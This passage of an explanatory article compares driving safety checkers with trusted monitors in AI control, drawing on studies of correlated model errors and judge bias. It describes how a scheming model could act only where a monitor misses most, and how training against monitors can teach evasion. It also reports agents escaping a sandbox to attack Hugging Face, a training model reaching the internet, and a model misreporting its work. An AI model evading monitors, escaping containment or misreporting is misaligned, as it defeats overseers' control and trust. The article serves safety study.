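| Prediction | Cruise, first impact with the pedestrian | A distance rule too late, a crossing rule in time | Possibly, by keeping track of her after the Nissan hit her |
| Prediction and planning | Waymo, school buses | Yes, with a rule about stop arms | Not needed, since the cars had responded to the bus |
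| Fallback, with tracking and map errors | Cruise, dragging | Yes, with a rule against moving after contact | Yes; wheel sensors ended the manoeuvre, but late |

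## Driving checkers and trusted monitors for AI systems

Developers of advanced AI systems also use one component to supervise another. In AI control, a branch of AI safety research, engineers plan for the possibility that a capable model is working against them. One proposed safeguard is a trusted monitor, a second model that reviews the first model's actions and that the engineers believe is not working against them. Like a driving checker, the monitor may fail in the same situations as the system it supervises.

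### What a trusted monitor does

A monitor may read the supervised model's instructions, replies, written reasoning and a record of its actions, such as the commands it ran. It can let the model continue, block an action, pause the work or alert a person. Engineers usually trust a monitor because it is less capable than the model it reviews and, in their judgment, too weak to devise and conceal a plan of its own. They also test it for signs of doing so. A trusted monitor can still make many mistakes, because this trust concerns only its intentions.

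OpenAI's internal monitoring is an example of such a review, though its reviewing models may or may not count as trusted in this sense. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes several stages. Small classifiers called activation probes first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. A reviewer model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can examine the evidence by running code in an isolated environment. Human responders handle alerts that may require intervention. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

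In a chain like this, a genuine incident reaches a person only if every stage passes it on. If three stages each pass on 95 per cent of incidents and miss the rest independently, 86 per cent reach a person. If they all miss the same incidents, 95 per cent do. Overlapping misses within the chain therefore do no extra harm, unlike overlapping misses between redundant sensors. Overlap is harmful here when the monitor fails in the same cases as the model it supervises.

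### Five points of comparison

| | Driving checker | Trusted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of trust | Short rules that engineers can prove correct | A belief that the monitor has no hostile intent |
| Specification | Distances, speeds and braking rates | Harm of many kinds, described in ordinary language |
| Inputs | Perception output, sometimes with separate sensors | Replies, reasoning, internal activity and records of actions |
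| Time to act | Fractions of a second | Seconds to hours |
| Fallback | Brake, stop or leave the road | Pause the model, withhold the action or call a person |

Driving checkers and AI monitors are trusted differently in large part because safe driving is easier to specify. RSS can require a gap of 43.2 m, but nobody has a formula for an unauthorised action. Deleting a file may be what the user asked for or a serious breach, depending on the conversation. A monitor that judges this is normally a neural network itself, so engineers cannot verify it as they would a short set of rules. This makes it more like Waymo's AI-based validation layer than Sha's Simplex.

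Driving rules stay as easy to verify when the policy becomes more complex. By contrast, OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company proposed industry-wide capability limits, the first of which focuses on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

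A monitor often has far more time than a driving checker. OpenAI tested its newer safeguards by replaying the activity that led to its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards after the attack and knew what they needed to catch.

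A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was still under way, so the team could investigate. But any harm that took less than 15 minutes could have been done before the alert.

A driving checker normally tests a command before the car carries it out. According to NDTV Profit, in frontier training runs and internal coding work, OpenAI's reviewer model reads the record at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. By then the agent has already acted, so such a monitor can prevent the next step but cannot undo a completed one, such as sending an email.

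An AI monitor often has a better fallback than a driving checker, because pausing a training run mainly wastes time and money, while stopping a car in a tunnel can cause a crash. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. For its models' long-running work, OpenAI has described a monitor that pauses the session and lets the user resume it after a false alarm. Pausing is less safe when an agent is halfway through moving a company's database. It also puts a developer at a disadvantage if rivals carry on, which OpenAI gives as a reason for common standards.

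### A model that might deceive its monitor

A learned driving policy does not try to deceive its checker. It may misjudge where a lorry is, but it does not time its mistakes for moments when the checker is likely to miss them. AI control is designed for models that might deliberately do this. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) defines scheming as a model hiding its true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals.

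A monitor's measured failure rate can understate how often it would miss harmful actions by a scheming model. Suppose a monitor reviews 100 equally common kinds of task, and misses 0.5 per cent of harmful actions in 99 of them and 50.5 per cent in the remaining kind. If harmful actions happen by accident and are spread evenly across the tasks, the monitor misses 1 per cent overall. But it would miss about half the harmful actions of a scheming model that could tell which kind of task was hardest to monitor and acted only there.

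The average miss rate matters for accidents, but a deliberate opponent can exploit the category where the miss rate is highest. Failure rates measured on ordinary inputs therefore do not carry over to deliberate attacks, although the test data may still reveal the weak category. In 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, this monitor would miss about ten, and half of those would come from the single weak category, which engineers would not see if they reported only the total.

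Driving systems also face deliberate opponents, such as the attackers in the lidar study described earlier, but those opponents are outside the car, and the driving policy gains nothing if the checker fails. When the supervised system is an AI model that may be scheming, the opponent could be the model itself. A monitor that is also an AI model might cooperate with it, which a distance formula cannot do.

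Developers have reason to doubt what recent models report about their own work. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. This is well short of scheming, since a model can misreport its work without pursuing a hidden goal, but it makes the model's own account a poor basis for monitoring.

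### When training weakens the contrast

A driving policy can learn to exploit a checker without intending to. Suppose engineers reward a policy for fast progress and penalise it whenever the checker rejects a proposal. The policy can reduce the penalty by driving more safely, or by driving dangerously in ways the checker does not detect. For example, if the perception system tends to overestimate the gap to dark vehicles, training may favour following them too closely.

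The invented figures below show how misleading the result could be.

| | Before training against the checker | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals rejected | 180 | 20 |
| Unsafe proposals approved | 20 | 40 |
| Coverage | 90% | 33% |

Twice as many of the policy's unsafe proposals would reach the road. The engineers might still conclude that the policy had become much safer, because they would see rejections fall by almost nine-tenths. The checker's old coverage figure would no longer apply, even though the checker had not changed.

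The same incentive arises when developers train a language model against its monitor. If they penalise the model for writing down an intention to cheat, it may stop cheating or only stop writing the intention down. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines therefore call for withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also treats avoiding incentives for evasion as part of designing a monitor. Driving engineers could apply the same precaution by keeping at least one checker out of training and using it only for tests.

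### What the monitor can see

A monitor that sees only what the supervised model reports has the same limitation as a safety checker that shares the driving policy's perception. If the model's summary omits a deleted file, the monitor can't flag the deletion, just as a distance rule can't flag driving too close to a pedestrian who is missing from the object list. The monitor will miss that deletion whatever the reason for the omission.

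Other inputs provide different degrees of separation.

| What the monitor reads | Closest equivalent in a car | How it could miss a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| The model's summary of its work | The policy's own object list | The summary leaves the action out |
| The model's written reasoning | A driving model's written trace of its reasoning | The model does not write down the relevant step |
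| The model's internal activity | Signals from inside the policy's network | The activity looks ordinary to the classifier |
| A log kept by the computer on which the model acts | A separate sensor | The action happens outside the logged system |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it. Monitorability therefore depends partly on the model being monitored, which is a weakness of written reasoning as evidence.

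Internal activity is harder for a model to leave out, but it still comes from the network being supervised, as does most of the information used by the guard on TransFuser v6. A log from the surrounding computer system is more separate because the model does not write it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can later alter, though this does not ensure that the log covers everything the agent did.

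### How often language models make the same mistakes

A monitor with separate inputs may still make the same mistakes as the model it monitors, because both learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses published results from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

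| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if they guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and his co-authors found that, on HELM, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement rate by only about 2 percentage points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. Their regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74 per cent of their shared errors. If one model were that far above average and the other equally far below, they would agree on about 58 per cent.

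The fact that a monitor comes from another supplier is therefore weak evidence that it will make different mistakes. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. A developer also needs to know how often the monitor errs when the supervised model does, which is the conditional term in the joint-failure formula. The table below combines Kim's agreement rates with invented accuracies. In this example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. A judge answers the same questions and accepts each of the model's answers that matches its own.

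| Judge | Questions it also gets wrong, out of the model's 10 | Chance of the same wrong answer | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, errors independent | 1 | 33% | 0.3 | 9 |
| 90% accurate, errors overlapping | 5 | 74% | 3.7 | 5 |
| 70% accurate, errors overlapping | 8 | 58% | 4.6 | 22 |

When its errors overlap with the model's, the equally accurate judge accepts 11 times as many mistakes as it would if their errors were independent. When the weaker judge and the model are both wrong, they are less likely to have chosen the same wrong answer. But the weaker judge is wrong so much more often that it accepts more of the model's errors overall. It also rejects 22 correct answers, an effect Kim and colleagues observed when they found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. This is a problem for trusted monitors, since engineers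 often choose the weaker model because it seems easier to trust.

A weaker monitor may do better when checking work is easier than doing it, as in Sha's sorting example. Some monitoring tasks are like this, such as detecting that an agent contacted a server outside its task. But checking a long piece of code for a subtle flaw may be nearly as hard as writing the code.

### Judges that favour similar models

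Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that assess an answer without seeing the answer key. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not treat two models as alike merely because both were usually right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

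Suppose two models are each 80 per cent accurate on questions with four options. If they erred independently, they would both be right 64 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 65.3 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is 0.42. A κ of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version of κ uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options.

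The team used 8,707 questions from a difficult benchmark. Each of 39 models answered them once as multiple-choice questions and once in free text. The team used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84.

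Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for larger ones. The larger judges were less biased, but all still showed some bias.

One example shows how large this effect could be. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The two models' multiple-choice accuracies were 41 and 51 per cent, respectively. If each model was as accurate in free text as in multiple choice, the judge's coverage, meaning the share of wrong answers it caught, was at most 49 per cent for the Qwen model and 67 per cent for the Llama model.

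Goel's team also grouped 130 models from a public leaderboard by accuracy and measured how similar each one was to other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, AI monitors will become more likely to share the supervised model's blind spots while developers come to rely on them more.

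Both studies have limits as evidence about monitors. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. Some of the overlap also comes from the benchmarks themselves. A question may have one especially tempting wrong option that models with quite different training would choose. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, which affects accurate models most. Above all, the tests cover factual and reasoning errors. A model that shares another's mistaken belief about chemistry might still notice that the other model had deleted a file without permission.

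### Failure modes shared by alignment methods

Shared training methods could also make a supervised model and its monitor fail from a common cause. If the same method leaves both with a hidden defect, the reasons for trusting the monitor are wrong too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far such weaknesses overlap by comparing seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions in which a method might fail.

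The conditions include very rapid gains in capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, and dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training but not in new situations. Dung and Mai judged each case by argument, without experiments. The table shows how many conditions could, in their judgement, make both methods in a pair fail.

| Pair of methods | Shared failure conditions, out of seven |
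|---|---|
| Training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong training (a weaker model supervises a stronger one) | 6 |
| Training on human feedback, and training on AI feedback | 5 |
| Training on human feedback, and representation engineering (adjusting the model's internal activity) | 2 |
| Debate (models argue before a judge), and representation engineering | 1 |

The methods that developers can most easily add to current systems share nearly all their failure conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They also point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. With perfectly coinciding failures, a single safeguard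 that fails 1 per cent of the time would be better than all ten.

These counts are only a rough guide, because one very likely shared condition could do more harm than five remote ones. The judgements are also uncertain. For one method, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, Dung and Mai rule out deception and collusion in their table but describe both as possible in their text. They call their analysis exploratory and do not cover monitoring. It therefore applies only indirectly to monitors, but it gives developers a reason to ask how a monitor was trained as well as who made it.

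### Safety cases and measuring what the monitor misses

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

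The guidelines combine containment, monitoring and training for good behaviour. According to The Indian Express, they call for live monitoring that catches a high share of misaligned actions, and for alerts that can automatically pause a run. They do not cover how a model is used after training. thezvi considers them a good list, but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems.

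Such an argument needs the same evidence as one for a driving checker. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. How much protection a second layer adds depends on how often it fails when the first has failed. The September incident, in which containment failed and the monitor worked, is one useful observation. A credible estimate of that rate would require many more observations, from incidents and from tests in which engineers know what the model did.

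The paired test proposed earlier for driving checkers also works well for monitors of AI systems. Engineers can collect cases in which a model took a harmful action and run the monitor on each case twice, once with its normal inputs and once with a complete record. If the monitor flags the action only when given the complete record, its normal inputs left out evidence of the harm and need improving. If it flags the action in neither run, it misjudged the evidence, and the monitor itself needs improving. For a model that might scheme, engineers would also need the monitor's worst result on any kind of task, because an average could hide it.

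thezvi argues that an attempted harmful action should count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. Counting attempts would also help developers measure how well their safeguards work. If a developer records only the five harmful actions that succeeded, it cannot tell whether its safeguards stopped 95 others or none.

Random checks can reveal some of what a monitor misses. Where OpenAI uses activation probes as the first stage, it sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they let through for further review, according to NDTV Profit. If that review finds five harmful cases, the best estimate is that the probes missed about 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 30 to 230. But this estimate includes only harm that the later review can recognise, so it will be too low if the reviewer shares the probes' blind spot, just as labels from a car's perception network omit the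 pedestrians it missed. Some of the sample should therefore go to people or to tools that work differently from the probes.

The distance proofs do not transfer to AI agents. They work because physics and agreed assumptions limit what the car ahead can do in the next few seconds, and because a stationary car is safe in most of the cases the rules cover. No comparable limit applies to the ways an AI agent might cause harm with access to a computer. The nearest equivalent is to restrict that access. OpenAI now says that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This rule is short and clear enough for engineers to test, but the system enforcing it can still have a gap, as the September misconfiguration showed.
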